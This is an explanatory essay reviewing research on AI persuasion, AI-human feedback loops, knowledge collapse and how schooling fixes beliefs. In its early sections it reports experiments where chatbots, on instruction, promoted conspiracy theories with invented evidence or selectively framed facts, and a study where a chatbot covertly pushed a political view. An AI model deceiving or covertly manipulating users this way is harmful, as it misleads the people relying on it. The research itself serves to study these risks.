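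In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of clearly false claims it made when promoting a theory fell from 23% to 6%, and its effect on belief fell by roughly two-thirds. The effect fell partly because the chatbot did not argue for the theory in some conversations, and in some of these it used accurate information to argue against it. When it did argue for the theory as instructed, it still raised belief by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, so a fact-checker who looked at each sentence separately would have found few errors.

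GPT-5.2 went further without any such instruction. When told to promote the theories and allowed to invent evidence, it complied only 21% of the time and usually argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points. The other three models readily made false claims. The fact-check rated 41% of Claude's claims for the theories as false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Claude still raised belief the most, which is another sign that a chatbot can mislead people without constantly making false claims.

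A company can therefore build a model that mostly refuses to promote falsehoods. That protects the public from users who would misuse the model, but much less from the company itself or from a government that controls it, because whoever trains the model can also train it not to refuse.

### Correction, and what people would say in public

The researchers told participants that the chatbot might have lied to them, and a second chatbot then corrected the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief in the theory by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the chatbot argued for it.

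New false beliefs, then, are not especially resistant to correction. But these people heard the correction within minutes, along with an admission that the first chatbot had been told to mislead them. In a society with a false consensus, nobody would be able to make that admission. The result does support the hope that rival AI systems could correct one another's errors, if people are willing to listen to more than one.

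In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. When the chatbot had argued against the theory, the percentage of people who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 points, and the percentage who would publish a post opposing it rose by 22. Far less changed when the chatbot had argued for the theory, and even people it had partly convinced were reluctant to repeat what they had heard. Claude and Grok each increased the percentage who would publish a supporting post by about 9 points, though neither increase was quite statistically significant, and Gemini had no clear effect.

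Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they share because sharing something false can damage their reputation. If so, falsehoods should spread less easily from person to person than the changes in private belief imply. However, most of these theories were already disreputable. If a falsehood were the respectable view, the same caution would probably discourage people from posting their doubts about it, a mild form of preference falsification.

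### Persuasive chatbots tend to be less accurate

Two large studies published in 2025 tested whether AI could change political opinions, which does not necessarily mean persuading people of anything false. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. A typical conversation moved people's agreement with a policy by 9.4 percentage points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

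They also checked 466,769 of the claims the models made and rated 81% accurate. The changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. For example, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than a version from August 2024, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. In the most persuasive combinations, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate.

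This doesn't mean that the inaccuracy persuaded people. The best predictor of a model's persuasiveness was how many factual claims it made, and models that made a great many claims got more of them wrong. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it became less accurate but no more persuasive.

That seems to conflict with the conspiracy experiments, where insisting on accuracy removed most of the effect. The likely explanation is that many true facts support most political positions, while few support the claim that aircraft trails are a government plot. If so, AI could most easily spread falsehoods that someone can support with selected true facts, such as a flattering history of one's own country.

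The other study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), covered real votes: the presidential elections in the United States and Poland, the federal election in Canada, and a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. A chatbot argued for a candidate or a side over three to five rounds. The effects were larger than those researchers usually find for political advertising, even though participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In Nature Asia's summary of the study, the political scientists Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn that such chatbots can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful", because a model's knowledge is uneven. Even an accurate model run by a well-meaning company could therefore favour one side.

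*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with championship debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 written conversations. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for them, and by 5.9 points more than the canvassers. Its advantage over debaters who had practised against it disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed, so the advantage seems to come from how much it can say. People could hardly tell when the AI was wrong. They were about as likely to feel that a persuader had made things up whether few or many of its claims were inaccurate, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

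### How much is left after a few months

Nobody has measured how long a falsehood taught by AI would last if nobody corrected it. The conspiracy experiments measured belief only within a single session, because it would be wrong to send people home believing something false. The evidence on how long AI persuasion lasts comes instead from studies of political opinions and of true corrections.

The political effects fade quickly at first. A month after talking to GPT-4o, the British participants in the 2025 study retained 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion. In the election experiments, roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. The comparison with human experts had the longest follow-up, with 2,782 people giving their opinions again five to ten months later. By then, AI's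 effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

Those figures suggest that the effect fades more slowly over time. If 40% of it survived each month, only about 1% would be left after five months (0.4⁵ ≈ 0.01), but about a seventh was left after five to ten months. The comparison is rough, since the figures come from different experiments with different models, but a small part of the change may be lasting. If these lasting changes add up, someone who often discusses a subject with the same chatbot could slowly change their views a lot. Otherwise, people will mostly return to their earlier views soon after the conversations stop, and maintaining a false consensus would require constant persuasion.

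The reduction in conspiracy belief in the 2024 study seems to have lasted better, since it was still present after two months. That might mean that true corrections last longer than other kinds of persuasion, but nobody has compared the two on the same subject. There is also weak evidence that corrections carry over to other beliefs. Two months after the first assassination attempt on Trump, a gunman hid on one of Trump's properties. Costello and colleagues found that people were less likely to think the truth about this incident would stay hidden from most people if a chatbot had argued against their earlier theory. After the Kirk experiment, they found no such effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting in Michigan, although belief in conspiracies generally was about 3 points lower.

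Studies of repeated conversations are only beginning to appear. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a collection of conversations in which 770 Italian adults discussed one topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with the same model once a week for four weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that changes in moral judgements after short exchanges were still present about two weeks later, but only 47 people, mostly in their early twenties, took part in the follow-up.

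### Eight weeks of ordinary use

The best test of repeated exposure so far is a field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot service and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks to get familiar with it. For the next eight weeks, some of the voters used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The rest used an ordinary version. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind about basic income.

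The eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, too small a change to distinguish from zero, though a more sensitive measure detected a slight effect. The one open conversation moved support by 21 points.

The quiet version failed partly because the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, although the researchers had chosen the topic for its links to jobs, money and AI. The chatbot never raised it with four in ten people, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to talk about the economy. Those who did encounter it changed their views only a little. People whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities to raise the topic heard more than twice as many of its arguments but were no more persuaded, and weekly surveys showed no sign of an effect building up. This is evidence against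 the idea that small lasting effects add up, at least over two months and for passing remarks.

Some users also rated the service as more biased than users of the ordinary version did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much effect, and that open persuasion would be easier to regulate and more likely to drive customers away.

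The earlier studies got larger effects partly because they paid for people's attention. Most people don't spend ten minutes arguing about policy with a chatbot unless paid to. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic showing that about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in one week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues more broadly that superhuman persuasion is now available to every political campaign and intelligence agency, so we should expect to see it working, and finds no evidence that it is. This is a reasonable inference about elections so far, but a campaign that used AI well would not advertise it, and the strongest models are recent.

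Political opponents also answer each other's claims. In these studies, apart from the corrections in the conspiracy experiments, participants heard the chatbot's case and gave their opinion before anyone could answer it. The results therefore probably exaggerate how persuasive AI could be in a country with an active opposition, and are a better guide to countries without one.

The field experiment is strong evidence against one route to a false consensus, in which a company secretly instructs its chatbot to insert a message into conversations. It has less bearing on the others. A ruler who permits only one chatbot doesn't need to be subtle, because annoyed users can't switch to another. In the unintended version, the chatbot gives wrong answers to questions that users ask, and someone who asks what caused a war or whether a medicine is safe wants to know and is already paying attention.

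People can also reasonably support or oppose basic income, and the voters already had views on it. None of these experiments lasted a year or tested people who were new to a subject, as children are when they learn it from a textbook. An effect that shrinks to a seventh of its original size within months gives little reason to expect one that lasts for generations, unless something keeps renewing it.

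### Are people gullible?

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks fears of mass persuasion rest on a mistaken view of human nature. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people do not simply accept what they are told, even when the majority believes it or someone charismatic says it. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, introducing its interview with him, says he thinks mass persuasion by religious leaders, politicians and advertisers is very difficult.

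According to the publisher-style summary *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, people have mental mechanisms of "open vigilance", which guard against harmful beliefs but let people change their minds when they see good evidence. They compare a claim with what they already know, and if it seems implausible they look at the argument for it. They also judge the source. *Not Born Yesterday*, in the New York Journal of Books, lists some questions Mercier thinks worth considering, including whether the source has been right before, how it got its information, and whether its interests match one's own. He also cites historical evidence that mass persuasion has often failed, from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns, according to the University of New England's announcement of a talk, also titled *Not Born Yesterday*. He explains the success of ideas such as the flat Earth without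 supposing that people are credulous.

The AI experiments count most against the idea that people can judge arguments well enough to resist bad ones. Participants responded to what looked like evidence, as Mercier would expect, but they could not tell real evidence from invented evidence during the conversation. Judging arguments carefully is little protection against someone who can supply any number of plausible claims faster than anyone can check them.

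The results are more mixed on whether people judge the source. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* that a chatbot persuades people less when they think it is politically biased. The users in the field experiment also became warier of a chatbot that kept pushing a view. But voters who knew that a chatbot was trying to persuade them still changed their minds. And in experiments by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people trusted a chatbot more the more conversational it was, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

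Mercier's claim that mass persuasion usually fails mostly holds up. The effects of AI persuasion fade, people hesitate to repeat dubious claims in public, and eight weeks of hints did almost nothing. But the evidence of failure comes from societies where propagandists had a reputation and people had other sources. In a review of the book, Harkness (2020) relays Mercier's own point that our instincts about trust evolved in a world where people knew one another for a long time and could test new ideas against experience. A chatbot that is right about recipes and spreadsheets builds the kind of track record those instincts rely on, but users can't tell from that record which subjects it gets wrong. Liao and Sundar found that people became more sceptical when they had a tool to verify what the chatbot told them. Without an independent check, vigilant people may still suspect that something is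 wrong, but they will have trouble finding out what.

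## Feedback between AI systems and the people they learn from

If the effect of a chatbot's arguments mostly fades within months, a false belief needs repeated reinforcement to last. A censor could provide this deliberately, but a feedback loop between AI and the people it learns from could also do so by accident.

Suppose a hundred gardeners start growing a new variety of bean and want to know how long it takes to ripen. Each keeps notes on their own plants and also asks the same chatbot, whose only information about the bean comes from them. By chance, the first plants ripen a little late, so the chatbot tells everyone that the bean ripens slowly. Each gardener takes this as a second opinion, although it is partly based on what they told the chatbot themselves. They grow more confident and report this to the chatbot, which then repeats the claim more firmly. Eventually everyone is so sure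 of the answer that results from new plants don't change their minds.

The gardeners' only mistake is to count the same evidence twice, and nobody in the story lies. Qiu and colleagues built their mathematical model to find out when that mistake is enough to stop a belief from changing.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In the model, N agents try to estimate an unknown number, such as the bean's average ripening time. In each round, every agent makes a new measurement, which is right on average but has a random error of typical size σ (its standard deviation). An agent's private estimate is the average of its own measurements so far. The model represents confidence in an estimate as its precision, which is t/σ² for a private estimate after t rounds.

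People also form a combined estimate, which mixes their private estimate with what others tell them. They hear only each other's combined estimates, so they can't tell how much of someone's confidence is second-hand. How much weight they give to others depends on a table of numbers called the trust matrix. The entry wᵢⱼ is agent i's trust in agent j. If it is 1, i takes j's stated confidence at face value, and if it is 0.1, i treats j's estimate as only a tenth as precise as j claims. Writing p for private precision and q for combined precision, the rule is:

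qᵢ(t+1) = pᵢ(t+1) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ qⱼ(t)

The combined estimate is an average of the private estimate and the other agents' combined estimates, weighted by the same terms.

The chatbot version has one AI and N − 1 people, who talk to the AI but not to each other. The AI trusts each person to the degree λ₁, and each person trusts the AI to the degree λ₂. If everyone's confidence rises by one unit, the AI adds up N − 1 discounted reports, so its own confidence rises by (N − 1)λ₁. Each person then discounts the AI's report and gains (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this product is below 1, the increase shrinks toward zero over repeated rounds, but if it is above 1, the increase grows without limit and overwhelms new measurements. For other patterns of trust, this runaway growth occurs when the trust matrix's spectral radius, its long-run growth factor per round, exceeds 1.

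With a hundred people and one AI, the threshold occurs when both kinds of trust equal 0.10. The table shows what the equations imply just below, at and just above that threshold if the AI has no measurements of its own.

| Trust (λ₁ = λ₂) | (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ | Each person's confidence after 100 rounds, as a number of measurements | Typical error after 100 rounds | Typical error after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
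| 0.09 | 0.81 | about 480 | 0.023σ | 0.007σ |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 2,550 | 0.012σ | 0.004σ |
| 0.11 | 1.21 | about 756,000 | 0.022σ | 0.022σ |

After 100 rounds, the hundred people have made a total of 10,000 measurements, so nobody should be more confident than 10,000 measurements justify. With trust set at 0.11, each person is about 75 times too confident. With trust at 0.10, they still converge on the truth, but they eventually become overconfident as well.

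After 100 rounds, the people above the threshold are about as accurate as the people just below it, and all three groups are far more accurate than someone who relies only on their own notes, whose typical error would be 0.1σ. Listening to the AI helps because the AI pools everyone's evidence. The harm comes later, when the other groups keep improving but the estimate of the people above the threshold stays where it is.

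### How wrong a "false" belief would be

According to Qiu and colleagues' theorem, the probability of converging on the true value is zero above the threshold. The printed statement uses the symbol for the private estimate, but they must mean the combined estimate, which is the one used in the proof. The private estimate is an average of unbiased measurements, so it converges on the truth whatever anyone thinks of the AI.

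"False" in the theorem means "not exactly true". An error that can take any value has no chance of being exactly zero, so the theorem would hold even if the belief were wrong only in the tenth decimal place. The table shows how large the error typically is. If individual bean plants typically ripen five days earlier or later than average, the frozen belief at a trust of 0.11 is typically off by 0.022 × 5 = 0.11 days, or under three hours. A gardener working alone would need about 2,100 plants to be as accurate. Even if the people and the AI trusted one another completely, the typical error would be no more than about 0.1σ, or half a day, because the average of everyone's first measurements is already that accurate.

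The theorem shows that a group can stop learning, which is a loss, but the group may already be very close to the truth when it stops. The model produces a seriously false belief only if something prevents people's errors from cancelling out.

The AI might learn from only a few people. With four people instead of a hundred and an equally strong feedback loop, the frozen error would be five times larger. Research on an older model, pioneered by Morris DeGroot in 1974, also suggests that it matters how widely influence is spread. In that model, people repeatedly average their opinions with their neighbours', and a certain kind of equality in the network is enough for them to learn the truth with high probability, according to *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014). *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (2026) adds an AI that collects opinions and feeds a single answer back into such a network.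 The AI's first answer depends on whose opinions its training counts, so people whose views are missing from the training data have no direct influence on that answer.

A mistake that everyone shares at the start matters more. Suppose a cold spring delays every gardener's first twenty plants by ten days, and later plants grow normally. At a trust of 0.11, the first twenty rounds of measurements have about 85% of the weight in the final belief, so the gardeners would keep believing that the bean takes 8.5 days longer than it does. This is much closer to a false consensus, and no amount of good evidence afterwards would correct it.

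But the gardeners would hold this belief even though their own notebooks contradicted it. After a thousand plants, each gardener's private estimate would be within about half a day of the truth. A real gardener would surely notice that the chatbot was off by more than a week and trust it less, but nobody in the model compares the chatbot's answer with their own estimate. The mechanism is therefore most plausible where real people can't easily make that comparison, as with a drug's rare side effects or the causes of a war.

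### Trust that never reacts

Qiu and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem in which trust can change, but only slowly, and must stay high enough to keep the loop above the threshold. The effect they describe as irreversible is therefore permanent only while people and the AI go on trusting each other too much. If trust on both sides fell from 0.11 to 0.09 at round 100, the inherited confidence would shrink by about 10% a round, and by round 200 the old belief would have only about 2% of the weight in what people thought.

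The risk of lock-in also depends on the size of the group. If the AI adds up everyone's confidence, larger groups need less trust for lock-in to occur. Qiu and colleagues call their condition "relatively weak" because a hundred people need a trust of only a little over 0.1. A million people would need only 0.001, which makes lock-in look almost certain for any popular chatbot. If the AI averages instead, so that its trust in each person is 1/(N − 1), the number of people cancels out of the formula and the threshold becomes λ₂ = 1. Each person would then have to trust the AI more than its stated confidence warranted, which is a much stronger condition. Qiu and colleagues recognise that trust may shrink as groups grow, noting that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends.

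The AI in the chatbot version also has no evidence of its own. Giving it a few measurements would not help much, because the general theorem already lets every agent make measurements, and above the threshold the feedback outweighs them all. It would help if developers made evidence override opinion, as they do when they train a system on problems whose answers a computer can check. A faulty proof fails the check however many users believe it, but most questions about history or politics have no such test. Qiu and colleagues list fact-checking and sources of ability that don't depend on humans, such as training on checkable problems, among the forces that could prevent lock-in. They leave open how these forces would interact with the feedback loop.

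### Retraining does less harm while people keep checking

A more recent model makes checking explicit. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, follow two quantities, the average error in what society believes (E) and the error in what the AI produces (Q). Without any regulation, each round changes them as follows:

E(next) = (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)αE + μQ]

Q(next) = γQ + (1 − γ)E

Here μ is the share of people's information that comes from AI, and α is the factor by which errors grow as people repeat them to each other. People remove a share δ of the error in each round, by checking or by forgetting. When the AI retrains, it keeps a share γ of its old error and takes the rest from society.

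Errors die out if (1 − δ)[(1 − μ)α + μ] is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. How quickly the AI retrains (γ) affects how fast errors grow or die out, but not which of the two happens.

Bos and Bosi conclude that regulators must filter more AI output as people rely on it more. Their equations don't support this for a society where errors would die out without AI, which requires (1 − δ)α to be below 1. As long as people check as much as before, errors also die out at every level of AI use, even with no filter. For example, if errors grow by a fifth as people repeat them (α = 1.2) and checking removes a fifth in each round (δ = 0.2), each round without AI multiplies errors by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. If half of people's information comes from AI, the factor falls to 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.88, because the AI in this model repeats errors without exaggerating them as people do.

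Errors can start to grow if AI makes people check less. If δ falls from 0.2 to 0.05 in the same example, the factor becomes 0.95 × 1.1, or about 1.05, and errors grow. Bos and Bosi think such a fall is likely. Later in their paper, they let people choose how much effort to put into checking. People put in less when AI content is common and unreliable, because checking then takes longer or helps less often. Checking is also more worthwhile when one's neighbours do it, so a decline can spread. Bos and Bosi cite evidence that AI has already reduced participation in online knowledge communities, where people used to correct each other for free.

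The danger therefore arises under nearly the same conditions in both models. A feedback loop between people and AI entrenches a serious error only if people also stop comparing what the AI tells them with anything else.

### Assistants that remember who their users were

A similar loop could keep people's values from changing. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind study a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. Each assistant builds up a picture of its user's values from the past, and its behaviour pulls the user back towards that picture even as circumstances, and the values that suit them, change.

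If suitable values change steadily, users always lag behind them. The lag is (v/w)(1 + α/λ), where v is how fast suitable values change, w is how fast people learn from experience, α is the strength of the assistant's pull (a different α from Bos and Bosi's), and λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the user. Without an assistant, the lag would be v/w. In the paper's default settings, α and λ are equal, so having an assistant doubles the lag. An assistant that updates quickly adds much less.

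Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden change. People with weakly aligned assistants recovered quickly, while those with strongly aligned ones seemed to get trapped in their old values. But the simulation ended 120 steps after the shock. The model's equations imply that, with other settings at their defaults, about 37% of the gap created by the shock would remain at that point and would still be shrinking. Because circumstances keep influencing people's values in this model, an assistant can delay adaptation to a single shock for a long time but can't prevent it.

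A delay can still be serious, and the paper describes two ways it could get worse. In the "trust trap", people decide whether to keep using an assistant based on how closely it agrees with them. If both are out of date in the same way, they agree perfectly, and the user sees no reason to stop. In "double stagnation", institutions follow public opinion, so assistants that hold back their users also hold back the institutions, and society as a whole changes more slowly.

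The proposed remedy is an assistant that exerts less pull when its user's values no longer fit the circumstances, which requires a way to measure the misfit. In the model, the right values are a known point, but in a real dispute people disagree about which values are right. The same problem would arise with facts, because if an assistant could detect when the public was wrong, most of the problem of false consensus would already be solved.

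### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also tried their idea with language models instead of equations. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, play a hundred people and the authority those people consulted. The opinions came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. There were four topics: whether public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's first election, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis.

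In each round, the authority read the group's opinions and announced one of its own, and the simulated people then updated theirs. Another model scored each opinion from 0 to 1, with the topic's extreme positions at the two ends. On all four topics, the group's opinions lost most of their variety and ended near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, opinions began in two clusters with an average near the middle, and after 200 rounds nearly all were close to 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report the same pattern in eight runs.

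The convergence is informative because no one told the simulated people to agree. Their extreme opinions are less informative because the instructions made them take sides. They were not allowed to call anything a complex issue and "must take a unambiguous stance" in fewer than ten words. The instructions also described the authority as having expertise, when all it had was the group's own opinions.

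The experiment also couldn't show convergence on a falsehood, because all four topics are largely matters of judgement. No new evidence arrived during the 200 rounds, so the result doesn't show that a group would resist evidence once it had agreed. Qiu and colleagues say later simulations should test this.

### A year of real conversations

Their evidence about real people comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's models over about a year, through a website that offered access to them. They removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated. From the rest they extracted about 5.4 million concepts, such as "climate change" or "meditation", and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure is the size of the smallest branch that includes two concepts picked at random from users' messages. It runs from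 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are unrelated. The main analysis covers only the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

If the feedback loop were narrowing people's ideas, variety should fall over time. Among these value-laden concepts, it fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with the older and cheaper GPT-3.5, and both trends were statistically significant. When the analysis included all concepts, variety fell with both models. The trends may have differed because people moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a difference on moral and political subjects.

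They then looked at the three dates when the website replaced a model with a newer version. Most outside influences change gradually, so a sudden bend in the trend on one of those dates suggests that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards all three times. Other measures gave mixed results for the last replacement, a GPT-3.5 update, with one trend bending upwards.

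The last test followed individual users, to rule out a change in who was using the site as the explanation. It covered the most active 1% of users and controlled for date, language and other differences. Version updates were associated with less variety on all six measures, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The result for the main measure was not (p = 0.07), and another was indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.98).

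Even a clear bend in the trend would not prove that the feedback loop exists. A new version has different strengths and weaknesses, so people may immediately start using it for different things. Variety could then fall even if the new version had learned nothing from its users. The study also assumes that each version had absorbed recent human opinions, which the researchers couldn't observe directly. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they "aren't yet certain why there are such drops" and call for randomised experiments, which AI companies are in the best position to run.

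Other research supports individual parts of the loop. The persuasion experiments show that AI can change people's opinions, and Qiu and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which AI amplified people's biases, though on artificial tasks such as sorting images. They used WildChat to look for the whole loop in ordinary use, but the result is suggestive at best.

### Why less variety doesn't mean more error

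WildChat records what people type, which is a poor guide to what they believe. If someone who used to ask about religion now asks only about tax law, their messages become less varied even if their beliefs haven't changed.

Variety also falls when people learn, so even a perfect record of everyone's beliefs would not settle the matter. In Qiu and colleagues' own model, the gardeners' opinions draw together as they approach the truth at a trust of 0.09, and as they freeze at 0.11. An observer who saw only the shrinking variety could not tell which group was which, because the groups differ in how they respond to new evidence, which a measure of variety leaves out.

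A chatbot can also narrow what people hear without telling them anything false. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, studied only questions with many valid answers, explanations or lines of reasoning, and found that leading models often kept to a small set of standard ones. Someone who has heard only the standard explanation of a war will be less ready to think of an alternative if that explanation turns out to be wrong. The best reason to worry about diversity loss is that it leaves a society with fewer rival ideas, which makes it harder to notice mistakes, the first stage of error correction.

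### The "knowledge collapse" reports

In early October 2026, several news reports warned that AI could cause a collapse of human knowledge. The headline of Cawley's *AI chatbots are slowly choking humanity* (2026) described a "vicious cycle" that could make the collapse global. The warnings seem to be based on a University of Copenhagen study of 27 language models, which the university had publicised a week earlier. A Ukrainian report from the same day as Cawley's, 24 Канал's *Штучний інтелект звужує кругозір людства і загрожує глобальним колапсом знань* (2026), cites the study as its source.

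In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) found that the diversity of claims made by AI models had increased substantially over three years in every model family they tested except Alibaba's Qwen. They asked the models about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop, using 200 differently worded requests for each. They then split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. Their measure of diversity, borrowed from ecology, is roughly the number of different claims a model makes, with rare claims counting for less. They present this increase as evidence against the idea that the diversity of models is stuck at a low level or falling.

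Every model still offered less variety than the top results of a Google search. The best model, GPT-5, scored 2,621 against 3,110 for search, which makes search 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, or GPT-5 about 16% less varied than search. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), wrongly described GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied, and the Ukrainian report repeated roughly the same figure. The true gap is probably larger than either figure, because the comparison method understated the variety in search results.

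The study compared models with each other and with search. It did not track what people came to believe or whether their beliefs found their way back into training, so it did not observe a vicious cycle. "Knowledge collapse" is the researcher Andrew Peterson's term for what might follow if people got most of their information through AI that offered an ever narrower set of views. It differs from "model collapse", in which AI systems get worse because they train on AI-generated text. Caswell (2026) reports in *The internet is full of AI slop* that even tiny amounts of real human data may prevent model collapse.

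Wright and colleagues cite Qiu and colleagues among the researchers who fear such a process. Their own finding that variety has grown is some evidence against it. But they measured what models write, so their study is not a replication of the WildChat study, in which Qiu and colleagues measured what users write, and users could become less varied even if models became more so.

Wright and colleagues also did not check whether the claims were true, so a model that produced a different falsehood each time would score very well. This makes it harder to interpret their finding that small models offer more variety than large ones. They suggest that large models repeat themselves because they memorise more of their training text, but small models also tend to make more mistakes, and varied mistakes would count as diversity.

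Other results bear more directly on who could notice an error. When Wright and colleagues asked language models in English about people and events from eight countries, the answers matched the English Wikipedia significantly better than the local-language one for five of the countries. The local-language Wikipedia was not a significantly better match for any of them. A mistake in English-language accounts of a foreign war, for example, could therefore reach people all over the world while the correction was in a language the models drew on less.

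Letting models consult web pages before answering made their answers considerably more varied. It also weakens the feedback loop by giving models information from outside their training. But Wright and colleagues warn that the benefit may depend on people continuing to write those pages. If AI-generated text came to dominate the web, a model that looked something up would increasingly be reading text written by other models.

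## Whether schooling can fix beliefs for a lifetime

A false consensus can last for generations only if people not yet born come to accept it. The persuasion experiments tested adults who already had opinions, and most of the effect on their politics faded within months. Schools reach people much earlier, teach them for ten years or more and test them on what they remember. If beliefs learned at school lasted a lifetime, whoever chose the lessons could renew a false consensus with every cohort (the people born or schooled in the same years).

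The lasting effect of schooling on beliefs is difficult to measure because governments tend to rewrite textbooks when much else is changing. If young people then think differently, the cause may be the lessons, or it may be the war or revolution that led to them. Some of the best evidence comes from Germany, where the Nazi regime taught children racial hatred for twelve years and then collapsed, and from China, where the government changed a textbook in different provinces in different years.

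### A childhood under the Nazis

Between 1933 and 1945, German teachers had to use the whole curriculum, not only biology, to convince children that race mattered and that Jews were inferior. Children also had to join the Hitler Youth, whose official training handbook devoted 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology.

*Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) looks for traces of that indoctrination half a century later, using a national survey from 1996 and 2006 with 5,300 respondents of German descent in 264 towns and cities. It counts people as "committed anti-Semites" if they gave strongly hostile answers (6 or 7 on a seven-point scale) to all three questions that concerned only Jews: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims.

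About 4% of all respondents met that standard. Among those born in the 1930s, who were between 6 and 15 when the war ended, about 10% did. That was more than double the share among people born in the 1920s or 1940s, and almost three times the share among people born after 1950.

People born in the 1920s also grew up under the regime, and on average they too were more hostile to Jews than other Germans. But only the women among them were more often committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth think the men differed because many of the most fanatical ones volunteered for the Waffen-SS and died. In support, they show that fewer men of that age from places with more anti-Semitic activity survived to be in the sample.

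The lessons worked best where people already agreed with them. Several German parties had campaigned on hatred of Jews before the First World War, so Voigtländer and Voth used old election results to measure each town's earlier prejudice. Their estimates imply that people born in the 1930s were about 4 percentage points more likely than others to be committed anti-Semites in towns where these parties had won no votes, and about 8 points more likely where the parties had won 10% of the vote.

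Voigtländer and Voth credit schools and youth groups more than other propaganda, partly by elimination, since the number of radios and cinema seats in a town made no detectable difference. Their study is better evidence about a Nazi childhood as a whole than about classrooms. Every German child went through the schools, so there is no comparison group without Nazi lessons, and the same children also lived through bombing and defeat.

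This is still striking evidence that beliefs can last in individuals. Some Germans schooled under the Nazis still believed what they had learned as children, even after fifty or sixty years in a country that, following the Allies' re-education programme, officially taught the opposite. However, about 90% of them did not meet the standard for committed anti-Semitism, or at least would not admit to such views in a survey. One of the most ambitious indoctrination programmes in history left only a minority with extreme views after it ended.

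It also mostly failed to reach the next cohort, and the belief shrank quickly across the country. But in towns where the 1930s cohort had the most extremists, people born after 1945, and even after 1975, were also more anti-Semitic than the town's old voting record would predict. Voigtländer and Voth call this an "echo effect". Their earlier working paper, *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (2012), also reported evidence that parents pass such attitudes on to their children.

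### A new textbook in China

Between 2004 and 2010, China's government introduced new politics textbooks for senior high schools. Officials said openly that they wanted to give students "a correct worldview". The new books devoted much more space to the rule of law and Chinese "socialist democracy", and the word "election" appeared 120 times instead of twice. They were also less favourable to free markets.

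Provinces switched in different years, and only for students who were just starting high school. In *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), Cantoni, Chen and colleagues used this to separate the effect of the books from everything else happening in China. Suppose one province switched in 2007 and another in 2008. Students who started in 2006 used the same book in both provinces, while those who started in 2007 used different ones. If a gap in opinion between the provinces first appeared among the 2007 students, the book was probably the cause.

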